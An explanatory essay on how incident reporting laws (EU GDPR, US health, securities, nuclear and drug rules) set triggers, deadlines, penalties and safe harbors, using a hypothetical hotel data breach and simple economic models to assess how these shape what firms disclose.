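# How reporting deadlines, agency powers and safe harbors affect what firms disclose about incidents

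## What is an incident reporting duty, and what makes a report good?

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation on a firm to tell a public agency when something has gone wrong with its products, systems or operations. Reactor operators, airlines, drug companies, carmakers, hospitals and nearly every business that holds personal data in Europe have one. Lawmakers have recently begun to extend the duty to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An incident is an event in which a product, system or organisation caused harm or exceeded its intended limits. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss, which only some of these laws cover.

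Governments want such reports for two reasons that are hard to reconcile. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and distinguished safety learning, which aims to prevent further accidents, from accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible when an accident happens. Few systems manage both. A firm that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet, but an agency that promises never to fine anyone loses much of its power over careless firms. Most disputes about how to write these laws stem from this conflict, and they concern how long the firm has to report, what the agency can do to it, and what protection it gets for reporting.

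### The parts of a reporting law

An ordinary data breach at a hypothetical Greek hotel group shows how such a law works. On Monday 2 March an intruder logs in to the group's booking system with a stolen staff password and copies guest records. On 16 March an automated alert flags the unusual download, but nobody opens it. On Tuesday 21 April a technician investigating a different fault notices the download in the logs, and by ten that morning the security team is sure that an outsider has guests' data.

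Whether the group must report depends on the trigger, the legal test for which events must be reported. Here the test is in Article 33 (*Chapter IV Controller and processor*) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. A firm must report every personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a German lawyer's guide, counts destruction, loss and alteration of data as breaches, along with unauthorised access. Where the risk is high, the firm must also tell the affected people. The theft of names and passport details easily meets the Article 33 test. If the stolen password had failed, there would have been no personal data breach to report, even if the attack had nearly succeeded.

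The clock start is the moment the deadline begins to run, which under Article 33 is when the firm becomes aware of the breach. European regulators take this to mean when the firm is reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. For the hotel group, that is 10 a.m. on 21 April. The deadline is 72 hours "where feasible", so the notice is due by 10 a.m. on Friday 24 April, and a later notice must give reasons for the delay. The recipient is the national data protection authority, in this case the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA).

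HDPA's *Notification of data breaches* lists the contents of a report: the nature and scope of the breach, the kinds of people affected, its cause and consequences, and the measures the firm has taken. A firm that lacks some of this information must still file, and may supply the rest in phases. A firm that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Confidentiality rules determine who else sees the report. Staff of European data protection authorities owe a duty of professional secrecy, whereas an American listed company that reports a cyberattack does so in a public filing.

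So the group files on Friday 24 April. It estimates that the thief took the records of 8,000 guests, names a stolen password as the cause, and says it has reset every staff login.

Other regimes would have treated the same events differently, mostly because they count the deadline from a different point. Suppose the stolen file had held patient records at an American hospital. *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), starts the clock on the day the hospital knew of the breach or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". A regulator could well argue that this was 16 March, when the alert fired, which would have given the hospital 60 days, until 15 May. The rule also presumes a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that anyone compromised the data, so doubt counts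 in favour of reporting.

Listed American companies face a third kind of deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to file a report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors. If the directors decide this on Thursday 30 April, the filing is due on Wednesday 6 May. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it (Greenberg Traurig, 2025).

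eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires operators to call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event. For most types, the deadline is counted from the occurrence itself. Reportable events include conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, so the rule covers near misses of a kind that Article 33 does not. Section 314.80 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations gives drug companies 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, counted from when they first receive word of it.

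| Regime | Trigger | Clock start | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Firm becomes aware | 72 hours, where feasible | National data protection authority |
| US health data law | Breach of unsecured health records, presumed unless the firm shows low probability of compromise | Discovery, or when reasonable diligence would have led to it | 60 days for 500 people or more; for fewer, 60 days after the calendar year ends | Department of Health and Human Services |
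| US securities law | Material cybersecurity incident | Firm's finding that the incident is material | Four business days | SEC, in a public filing |
| US nuclear reactors | Listed events and emergencies | Mostly occurrence; for an emergency, its declaration | One, four or eight hours | NRC |
| US drug reactions (marketed drugs) | Serious and unexpected reaction | Company first receives the information | 15 calendar days | Food and Drug Administration |

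US hospitals can have much longer to report a small health data breach to the government than to notify the people affected. A hospital that discovers a breach affecting 400 people on 5 January 2026 must write to them within 60 days, but has until 1 March 2027 to tell the Department of Health and Human Services.

The European row may change, though the 72-hour deadline still applies. The European Commission has proposed to extend the deadline to 96 hours and to raise the threshold, so that firms would report only breaches likely to bring a high risk to the authority. The EU's data protection authorities back both changes, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October that also favours longer deadlines, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). *New EU data rules promise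 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) explains that talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree their own position.

### Five parts of disclosure quality

Disclosure quality has five distinct parts: coverage, timeliness, accuracy, candour and usability. Whether the hotel group filed a good report depends on which part is meant.

Coverage is the share of events meeting the trigger that reach the agency. It is a property of the reporting system as a whole, and it falls when firms keep reportable events to themselves, which is called under-reporting. Timeliness and accuracy are properties of a single report, and in the hotel case they conflict. Forensic consultants finish work on 12 June and put the true number of guests at 31,000. Friday's notice was on time, but its number was wrong by a factor of almost four. If the hotel group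 had waited for the consultants, it would have filed the right number seven weeks late. During that time, no one outside the firm could have warned the guests or checked whether the same thief was inside other hotels.

Candour is different from accuracy. The figure of 8,000 was wrong but honest. Suppose the notice gave 21 April as the date of discovery and left out the unread alert of 16 March. Every sentence in it would be true, but the HDPA would lack the fact that best explains why the theft went unnoticed for seven weeks. That fact is also the most likely to earn the group a fine, so the group's lawyers have a strong reason to scrutinise the paragraph that would disclose it.

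A usable report is one the recipient can act on, compare with others or learn from, and plenty of accurate, punctual reports are not usable. Greenberg Traurig found that when American companies amended their cyberattack filings, it was often unclear when they had learned the additional facts, which makes it hard to judge whether the first filing was careless or just early. In Europe, the data firms report are not comparable, according to an official working document published by the Council of the EU. It cites a survey in which 82% of entities said they must notify more than one authority of a cyber incident, and 21% said five. The survey came from the European Cyber Security Organisation, an industry-led body with an interest in less paperwork, but a regulator would share the complaint about comparability.

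Broader coverage can also make reports less usable. If every hotel reported every email sent to the wrong guest, the theft of 31,000 records would be hard to find among them. The SEC faced a form of this over-reporting soon after its rule took effect, when companies used Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which is meant for material cyber incidents, to announce incidents they had not found to be material. The SEC (2024) asked them to put such notices under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary news, and warned that investors would otherwise mistake trivial incidents for serious ones. Companies seem to have followed this request. Of the 41 that Greenberg Traurig counted as disclosing a new incident since April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05.

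### Three intervals, one deadline

The time a firm takes to report an incident can include three delays: from occurrence to detection, from detection to the first report, and from the first report to the full account. In the hotel case, these lasted 50, 3 and 49 days, for a total of 102 days from the theft to the full account. The 72-hour deadline governed three of those days, and a 96-hour deadline would have governed four.

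This is why a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the longer European deadline to make "very little difference for most companies". Initial notices would lack detail under either deadline, because a firm needs far more than an extra day to gather the facts. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic supports it.

Logging, staffing and luck determine how soon a firm detects an intruder, and a deadline that starts at detection cannot shorten that time. It may even slightly discourage firms from looking, since a firm that finds fewer incidents has fewer deadlines to meet. The American health data rule reduces this incentive by starting the deadline when a diligent firm would have known of the breach, which can be before the firm detected it. Counting from occurrence would cover all the time before detection, but it suits only events that are noticed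 immediately, such as a reactor shutdown seen by control-room staff. Had Article 33 counted from occurrence, the hotel group would have missed its deadline on 5 March, 47 days before anyone there knew of the theft.

The time between the first report and the full account is regulated even more loosely. Article 33 asks for further information "without undue further delay" but sets no number of days. The nuclear rule is stricter here than its deadlines in hours suggest: during an event, the operator must immediately report worsening conditions, the results of its own assessments and any plant behaviour it does not understand. Whether a rule can shorten this period without making the first notice worse is a separate question from how long the first deadline is. A study that finds "faster reporting" has to state which of the three delays it measured.

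### Three kinds of enforcement power

"Enforcement" is also used loosely for three different powers. The HDPA can punish the underlying conduct, meaning what the firm did or failed to do that led to the incident, by fining the hotel group for weak login security and an ignored alert. It can punish reporting failures alone, by fining the group for filing late, falsely or not at all. It can also compel evidence, by demanding the system logs or inspecting the premises. If the group chooses not to mention 16 March, the HDPA is likely to find out about it only by compelling evidence.

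These powers should have different effects on whether a firm reports an incident. The threat of a fine for bad security discourages reporting, while the threat of a fine for silence encourages it, but only if the authority has some chance of discovering the silence. That chance comes from the authority's power over evidence, which reporting laws often include. A European firm must document every breach, including those it decides not to notify, so that the authority can check its decisions. An American hospital that has improperly disclosed health data must prove either that it sent all the required notices or that the event was not a breach. An NRC official can ask a reactor operator to keep a line open for as long as an event lasts.

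When someone reports that people tell more to an agency "without enforcement powers", it matters a great deal which power the agency lacked. Wei and Heim give the example of a voluntary scheme that asks firms to report to their own regulator, which they expect to fail if the prospect of fines deters firms from reporting. Their argument concerns punishment for the underlying conduct, in a system where firms face no penalty for staying silent. It does not show that a mandatory scheme would gain from dropping its penalties for failing to report, or from giving up inspections. Most regulators, including the HDPA, hold all three powers at once, which makes the separate effects hard to identify in real data.

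### The hidden denominator

A more serious problem with the data is that the agency cannot tell what share of incidents firms report. If *N* events meet the trigger in a year and firms report a share *c* of them, the agency receives *R = c × N* reports and observes only *R*. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 150. Incidents may have risen from 200 to 300 while firms kept reporting half, or incidents may have stayed at 200 while firms became more honest and reported three-quarters instead of half. The agency receives the same number of reports in both cases, so a minister could present the increase as either more incidents or better reporting.

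Researchers can estimate how many incidents go unreported in a few ways, all imperfect. The most direct is to take a list of incidents that someone else compiled for another purpose and check what proportion also appears in the agency's file. If 30 of the 50 incidents on the outside list are in the file, estimated coverage is about 60%. This estimate is usually too high, because conspicuous events tend to appear on both lists. Wei and Heim cite a study by Dolbeer that put the reporting of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft at 91%, with at least ten systems besides the main one feeding the database. Firms are unlikely to report their own mistakes at anything like that rate, because mistakes are embarrassing in a way that bird strikes are not.

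A before-and-after comparison tracks the number of reports across a change in the law. It can mislead if something else changed that year, or if the law changed which incidents must be reported as well as the deadline. The pending European amendments would change both. If they pass, notifications will probably fall, but the drop will be almost no evidence of whether a 96-hour deadline makes firms more or less forthcoming. Comparisons across American states, which have their own breach laws with different deadlines and starting dates, work better because states that did not change their laws show what would have happened anyway. However, national firms may follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which weakens the comparison.

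Late discoveries are the remaining source of evidence about incidents that firms missed or hid. If the hotel group had kept quiet and its guests' records had turned up for sale in August, the HDPA could have searched its file, found no notice and counted one unreported breach. The nuclear rule produces such evidence by design, because operators must report listed events that they discover up to three years after the fact. Late discoveries give only a minimum count, and a biased one, because a data theft is more likely to come to light if the thief sells the data than if the thief keeps it.

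## What does economic theory predict a firm will report?

A firm that discovers an incident can report it and take the consequences, or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Economists model this choice as a gamble with known odds. The model is a crude picture of a company in a crisis, but it specifies when a firm will report, and so suggests which incidents an agency won't hear about from firms.

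### The reporting condition

Let *R* be the liability that follows a report, including fines for the underlying conduct, lawsuits and lost customers. Let *p* be the chance that the agency finds an incident the firm has hidden, and *S* the extra penalty for silence. A firm that reports pays *R* for certain. A firm that hides pays nothing if its luck holds and *R + S* if it does not, so on average it pays *p(R + S)*. If it cares only about the average, it reports when

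*R ≤ p(R + S)*, which is the same as *S ≥ R(1 − p)/p*.

Suppose the liability *R* is €10 million and the probability of discovery *p* is 0.2. The odds against discovery are four to one, so the penalty for silence must be four times the liability, or €40 million, to make the firm report. If the penalty were €20 million, the firm would hide the incident, because silence would cost it €6 million on average (a fifth of the combined €30 million liability and penalty) and a report would cost €10 million. Real penalties often fall short of the required level. Under the GDPR, the fine for failing to notify could reach €40 million only for a firm with a turnover of at least €2 billion.

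The condition comes from Kaplow and Shavell's (1994) *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, which examines why a state would use self-reporting. In their model, an agency that receives no reports examines a share *p* of the population and fines each culprit it finds an amount *s*, so a culprit expects to pay *ps*. The agency then offers a fixed fine *r*, equal to *ps*, to anyone who reports themselves. (In the notation above, *r* is *R* and *s* is *R + S*.) Reporting now costs no more than hiding, so culprits report. Their expected fine for an incident is unchanged, so they take the same care to avoid one. The agency saves the expense of examining firms that have already reported, and those firms face a certain fine instead of an uncertain one, which benefits any that dislike risk. The argument also covers accidents, where a firm can only reduce the chance of harm.

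The *p* in the formula is the chance that the agency inspects a firm multiplied by the chance that it recognises an incident when it does. An agency that inspects 40% of firms and misses half of the incidents at those firms has a *p* of 0.2. Kaplow and Shavell showed that such errors make self-reporting more valuable, because without it the agency would have to examine more people to achieve the same deterrence.

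Handling reports also costs money. In their model, self-reporting saves money only if *p* times the cost of an examination exceeds *1 − p* times the cost of processing a payment. At a *p* of 0.2, an examination must cost more than four times as much as processing a payment. For minor harms, reports may not be worth the processing cost, which is a reason to require them only above a threshold.

### Penalties, checks and safe harbors compared

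An agency that wants the €10 million incident reported can raise the penalty for not reporting, check more firms, or offer a safe harbor that reduces liability for firms that report.

| Approach | *R* (€ million) | *p* | Smallest *S* that works (€ million) | What an incident costs the firm (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty for silence | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| Safe harbor | 2 | 0.2 | 8 | 2 |
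| More checking | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

The safe harbor cuts a firm's penalty from €10 million to €2 million. A firm caught hiding loses the €8 million discount and pays the full €10 million. The agency needs no new fine for hiding, because the threat of losing the discount is enough.

The drawback, shown in the last column, is that an incident now costs the firm €2 million instead of €10 million, so the firm has less reason to prevent one. How much this matters depends on what the safe harbor replaces. If there was no penalty for silence and firms were hiding everything, an incident already cost them only €2 million on average, a fifth of €10 million, so the safe harbor brings in all the reports without reducing deterrence. If it replaces a credible €40 million penalty for silence, it reduces deterrence by four-fifths and brings in no additional reports. People who argue about safe harbors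 are often comparing them with different alternatives.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how a reporting duty pushes AI vendors to reduce risk. The added pressure depends on the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the enforcement that follows. A duty with a narrow scope, patchy compliance or weak follow-up therefore adds little pressure, even if its written requirements are strict.

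### Hiding and not knowing

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) applies this kind of reasoning to cyberattacks. It models two firms with linked systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. An authority collects reports and uses them to help firms protect themselves. Reporting carries "disclosure costs", such as paperwork and lost reputation, so the authority audits firms at random and fines any with an unreported breach.

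Solving the reporting condition for *p* gives the lowest audit rate that makes firms report, which is the disclosure cost divided by the sum of the disclosure cost and the fine. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all firms. Germany had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so Laube and Böhme arrive at 40,000 audits in each period. Without audits, no fine, however large, would make a firm report.

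Disclosure costs also limit how much a safe harbor can encourage reporting. Laube and Böhme cite an estimate that firms lose an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach, a loss no agency can waive. If €7 million of the €10 million liability came from customers and lawsuits, a complete amnesty from fines would still leave *R* at €7 million, and the penalty for silence would have to be €28 million to make reporting worthwhile. Keeping the report confidential might then do more to encourage reporting than forgiving the fine.

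In the model, audits never miss a breach, which is a generous assumption. Firms miss 20% of their own breaches, a figure based on old tests of intrusion detection software. An audit cannot distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both pay the fine. An authority that raises fines to save on audits therefore also increases the penalty for firms that did not know they had been breached. Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting is most worthwhile where breaches spread easily, disclosure costs little, firms detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice. They found no empirical evidence for that last condition. In the journal version, *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities* (2016), they also doubt that regulators can set the fine at the right level.

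Fining only the firms that knew about their incidents would spare the innocent, but it would also discourage firms from looking for incidents. In the worked example, a firm that knows about its incident and reports it pays €10 million. A firm that never finds out pays €10 million only if the agency discovers the incident, which is €2 million on average. Not knowing therefore saves the firm €8 million on average, a strong reason not to buy better monitoring. Firms have other reasons to look, since an intruder found early does less damage. In Laube and Böhme's companion model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms under a reporting duty instead spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices move spending back towards prevention.

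### Crying wolf

The analysis so far assumes the firm knows whether its incident met the trigger, but often it can only guess. Let *q* be the chance that an event is reportable, and suppose that each filing costs €20,000 in staff and legal time. Suppose also that lawmakers, to be on the safe side, set the penalty for silence at €60 million, with *R* still €10 million and *p* still 0.2. The expected cost of filing is €20,000 plus *q* × €10 million. The expected cost of silence is *q* × 0.2 × €70 million, or *q* × €14 million. Filing is cheaper when *q* × €4 million exceeds €20,000, which happens when *q* is above 0.5%, so the firm will report even events that it thinks are 99% likely not to be reportable.

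With a penalty of €41 million, the firm would file only above 10%. But lawmakers do not know *p* accurately enough to set the penalty at that level, and *p* differs between firms. A firm with a 10% chance of discovery would hide incidents even under the €60 million penalty, because silence would cost it only €7 million on average. The same law can therefore produce too many reports from firms that are easy to catch and too few from firms that are hard to catch.

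Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models how banks report suspected money laundering. American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US government agency, when a transaction looks like laundering. In the model, the government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that prosecutors later prove was laundering, but never for reporting an innocent one. Monitoring costs the bank money and gives it only an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is laundering. The report is too brief to convey how suspicious the bank is.

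If the fine is too low, the bank does not bother to monitor. With a moderate fine, it monitors and reports only the transactions that look suspicious. With a very high fine, it reports everything. Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. Among the transfers that look suspicious, one in twelve is laundering. If the bank reports every transfer, only one in a hundred reported transfers is laundering, so investigators are no better informed than if they had no reports. Takáts ranks this outcome below having no fine, because the bank pays for monitoring and filing that help nobody.

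Takáts's 2006 working paper compares the theory with American data. The number of reports banks filed grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's own fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly flat.

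This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because it consists of a few annual figures for one country, with nothing to compare them against. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities for other reasons, particularly after the attacks of September 2001, and prosecution counts leave out other uses of the reports, such as intelligence. But FinCEN, which receives the reports, warned in 2005 that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", and its director, William Fox, described "defensive filing" as a challenge to the whole regime. The number of reports kept growing, from about 840,000 in 2014 to over 1.1 million in 2019 (Gao et al., 2022). However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* that inspections in Italy increased other reports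 as well as low-quality ones, which counts against the theory.

Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the worked example, raising the cost of filing from €20,000 to €400,000 would lift the firm's threshold from 0.5% to 10%. More surprisingly, the model implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, which raises *p* and makes the old fine excessive.

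Another remedy is to make reports less crude. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that pool their estimates of how risky each transaction is. A bank that flags a customer bears the full compliance cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it understates the risk. In a simulation, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% for no sharing and 87% for rewarding banks whose estimates later proved accurate. The data were synthetic, so the percentages only illustrate the argument. Rewarding accuracy also requires someone to eventually establish the truth about each transaction, and an incident agency may not be able to do the same for incidents. Firms have less to lose by reporting when they benefit from hearing about each other's incidents, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*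 (2025) expects reporting systems to work better for risks where this is true.

### What a firm gains by waiting

The reporting condition does not include timing, so a firm that intends to report must still choose when. Waiting lets the firm learn more, which makes it less likely to have to correct its report. It also lets the firm shape the account by repairing the fault before describing it and having its lawyers settle the wording. The agency also benefits from better facts but gains little from a polished account, and from outside it can seldom tell which of the two a late filer was waiting for.

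Most theory on delay concerns voluntary announcements to investors. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm whose investors do not know whether or when it has learned something. The firm can therefore hold back bad news until bad news about the market prompts it to disclose. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) found that investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, which rewards waiting. Agencies differ from investors, but they have the same difficulty knowing when a firm learned something.

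Suppose the penalty for silence is €20 million and reporting would cost the firm €8 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, silence costs €4 million on average, so the firm hides the incident. If a journalist then calls and the chance rises to 60%, silence costs €12 million on average, so the firm files that afternoon. The agency gets the report when it is about to learn of the incident anyway. Kaplow and Shavell noted that the discount for a confession should be large when the police have little evidence and small once they have plenty. By that logic, a safe harbor that is as generous on day 300 as on day 3 gives the firm little reason to report early.

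A deadline makes late reporting an offence. A firm loses little by waiting until the deadline, so filings should bunch just before it, and a shorter deadline should make them bunch earlier. A shorter deadline should not persuade firms that expect to do better by hiding an incident. It may even lead a few more firms to hide incidents, since a firm that must report before it has repaired anything faces a worse reaction.

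Shorter deadlines can also increase over-reporting. Suppose the firm facing the €60 million penalty has 100 security alerts, each with a 2% chance of being reportable. If it has learned nothing more after three days, it files all 100, because 2% is above its 0.5% threshold. With 30 days to investigate, it would have filed about two. The firm later retracts the other 98 or so reports, or they stay in the agency's files as noise, even though it was honest throughout.

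When a reporting deadline runs from the firm's own finding that a breach occurred, a tighter deadline also gives the firm a reason to delay that finding. It can do this without falsifying anything, for example by having its security team wait for the consultants' report before calling the event a breach.

### Where the model fails

The people in a firm who decide what to report have different incentives. The technician who made the mistake may be the only person who knows about it, and risks losing their job by speaking up, while the company bears the penalty for silence. Kaplow and Shavell point out that an employer can run the same scheme internally, by treating staff who own up more leniently than staff it catches. Senior managers may leave before an incident is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20% overall but only 5% before the chief executive retires, a penalty must be 19 times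 the liability, and fall on the chief executive personally, to persuade them to report the incident.

The chance of detection also depends on what firms report. Honest reports raise *p* because they free inspectors to check other firms, but needless reports take up inspectors' time and lower it. If *p* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty for silence would have to rise from €40 million to €90 million, so over-reporting by some firms can lead to under-reporting by others. Detection also varies from one incident to another, and firms often know which ones nobody will find. The agency's file will therefore over-represent incidents that would have come out anyway.

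A firm may also fail to report an incident out of ignorance. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that does not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. No penalty for silence can make a firm report what it does not know, although the right penalty might lead it to find out.

Finally, these models treat a report as something a firm either files or does not, so they reveal little about how candid it will be. But the condition can also be applied to each fact in a report. Suppose that mentioning the unread alert would add €5 million to the hotel group's fine, and that the authority had a 10% chance of finding the alert in the logs. The penalty for leaving it out would have to be €45 million to cancel out the expected saving. A firm can easily have good reason to file on time, give an honest count of the victims and omit the most damaging fact.

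### Predictions to test

1. Penalties for silence increase reporting only where the agency has some independent way of finding hidden incidents.
2. More inspections bring in more reports, including serious ones.
3. Safe harbors bring in more reports, but the effect is small where publicity and lawsuits make up most of the liability.
4. Beyond some level, heavier penalties for silence mostly add trivial reports, and the share that leads to any action falls.
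5. Shorter deadlines bring earlier first reports, with less detail and more corrections and retractions, and leave most deliberate hiding as it was.
6. Reports of old incidents cluster after leaks, announced inspections and similar disclosures by other firms.

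## Do shorter deadlines bring faster reports or worse ones?

The reporting model predicts that a shorter deadline brings earlier but thinner reports and does little to prevent deliberate hiding. A proper test would require an agency to change its deadline and nothing else, which agencies hardly ever do. The available evidence is indirect and covers how often firms miss a fixed deadline, when they choose to publish bad news, and what happened to other documents, mainly company accounts, when firms had less time to prepare them.

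### How often firms miss the deadline

Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined more than 1.6 million of these reports, sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between January 2004 and June 2014, and found that 9.9% were late, according to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported*. Companies filed 5.2% of the reports between day 16 and day 90 and 2.2% between day 91 and day 180. They filed another 2.5%, about 40,000 reports or a quarter of the late ones, after day 180.

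Companies usually took longer to report deaths than other events. In The Minnesota Daily's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*, Karaca-Mandic suggested that this may be because investigating a case can take more than 15 days, or because firms are selectively withholding bad news. The rule does not allow extra time for checking. The 15 days start when the company first hears of the reaction, and later findings belong in follow-up reports. An investigation could explain a report on day 25, but it is a poor explanation for one on day 200.

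Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, blamed the delays on a lack of penalties, noting in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* that no company had faced disciplinary action for filing late. That may well explain the late reports, but nine in ten still arrived on time, which suggests that much of the punctuality comes from routine once a company has a department whose job is to file.

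The 9.9% is probably too low. A company can escape the 15-day deadline by classifying a serious reaction as minor, and the FDA has accused some manufacturers of doing so. The study also covers only reports that companies eventually filed, so reactions they never reported don't count as late.

Medical device makers have 30 days to file most reports, twice as long as drug companies, but they miss the deadline more often. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in the *BMJ*, examined about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days, 4.5% between day 31 and day 180, and 9.1% after day 180. The rest had missing or unusable dates. Excluding those, 16% of device reports were late, compared with 10% of drug reports. Three manufacturers filed more than half of the late device reports.

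The comparison is evidence against the idea that firms file late mainly because they have too little time. Two-thirds of the late device reports were more than five months past an already generous deadline. But the comparison doesn't show that longer deadlines make firms slower, because devices differ from drugs, the two studies cover different years, and a few companies with bad reporting habits can change the device figure a lot.

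British data breach reports come closer to a before-and-after comparison. Redscan, a security company, used a freedom of information request to obtain about 180 reports that businesses had made to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, in the year before the 72-hour rule took effect in May 2018. The businesses took an average of 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 days to report it. Only about a quarter reported within 72 hours of discovery.

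The 21-day average can't be compared with the ICO's later figures to show how much the deadline sped up reporting. A few very slow firms can inflate Redscan's average (one took 142 days), while the ICO sorts later reports into bands, such as under 24 hours and 24 to 72 hours. The mix of firms reporting also changed. Before May 2018 most British companies had no legal duty to tell the ICO about a breach, so the firms in Redscan's sample were largely reporting voluntarily. The ICO received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 in the first year of the new rule. Most of the later reports came from firms that would previously have said nothing, and nobody knows how long those firms would have taken to report without the deadline.

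### Burying bad news

A firm can meet its deadline and still choose which day to announce a breach. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined whether firms announce breaches on days when other news is likely to overshadow them. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movements, and combined it with a measure of "news pressure", the amount of other major news that day.

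Foerderer and Schuetz estimated a median fall in market value of $347 million on a day with average news pressure, and $85 million when news pressure was one standard deviation above average. They think this might explain why earlier studies disagreed about how much a breach costs. If so, the 2.1% average loss that Laube and Böhme used in their model depends partly on which days the firms in that sample picked to disclose.

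According to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022), the researchers also say that firms deliberately disclose breaches on busy days. The price estimates alone do not establish intent, since investors would overlook a breach on a busy day even if the firm had chosen the date at random. That requires separate evidence of how firms choose when to disclose.

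Foerderer and Schuetz want lawmakers to leave firms as little room as possible, because a longer deadline gives them more time to plan the announcement, according to TUM (2022), the Technical University of Munich, where Foerderer works. The logic is sound, but only very short deadlines would make much difference. Suppose that one day in six is busy enough to hide a breach and that busy days fall at random. A firm with 60 days to announce is practically certain to get at least one, and so is a firm with 30, whose chance is above 99%. With three days the chance drops to about 40%. Halving a 60-day limit would therefore do almost nothing to stop strategic timing. (Real news comes in runs, and firms cannot always see a busy day coming, so all these chances are somewhat too high.)

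The finding does not clearly justify even a three-day limit. The study concerns public announcements, and a firm gains nothing by timing a confidential report to an agency for election day. A legislature could require a confidential report within three days and let the agency decide when to publish it. The firm could then no longer choose the day of publication, and the public statement would not be rushed.

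The recommendation does not account for firms' option to stay silent. If burying the news makes a breach cheaper to announce, preventing burial makes silence more attractive. Under the reporting condition from the previous section, a 20% chance of discovery means the penalty for silence must be four times the liability. If the fall in market value is the whole liability, a firm that expects to lose $85 million needs a penalty of $340 million to make it report, and one that expects to lose $347 million needs a penalty of almost $1.4 billion. A deadline short enough to stop firms timing their announcements could therefore persuade some to stay silent, unless the agency also gets better at finding hidden breaches.

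### Accuracy under time pressure

Company accounts provide the best evidence on how having less time to write a document affects it. In the early 2000s the SEC cut the time that larger listed companies had to file their annual report, Form 10-K, from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75, and later to 60 for the very largest companies. Every company still had to file, so none could respond to the shorter deadline by not reporting.

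Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that earnings quality, a measure of how faithfully reported profits reflect the underlying business, fell after deadlines were shortened. They interpreted the fall as a sign of poorer audits. The result is persuasive because quality fell only at companies where the new deadline reduced the number of days between the year's end and the auditor's signature. Companies that had always finished early were under the same rule but showed no such decline. The decline was larger among the smaller affected companies, and larger after the first cut than after the second. Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said time pressure made it harder to obtain and assess complicated valuations.

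*Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* examines the same change by looking at when accounting errors began, since a misstatement may come to light years after a company first makes it. If the shorter deadline caused errors, they should originate in the period just after it took effect. More errors did originate in that period among the affected companies.

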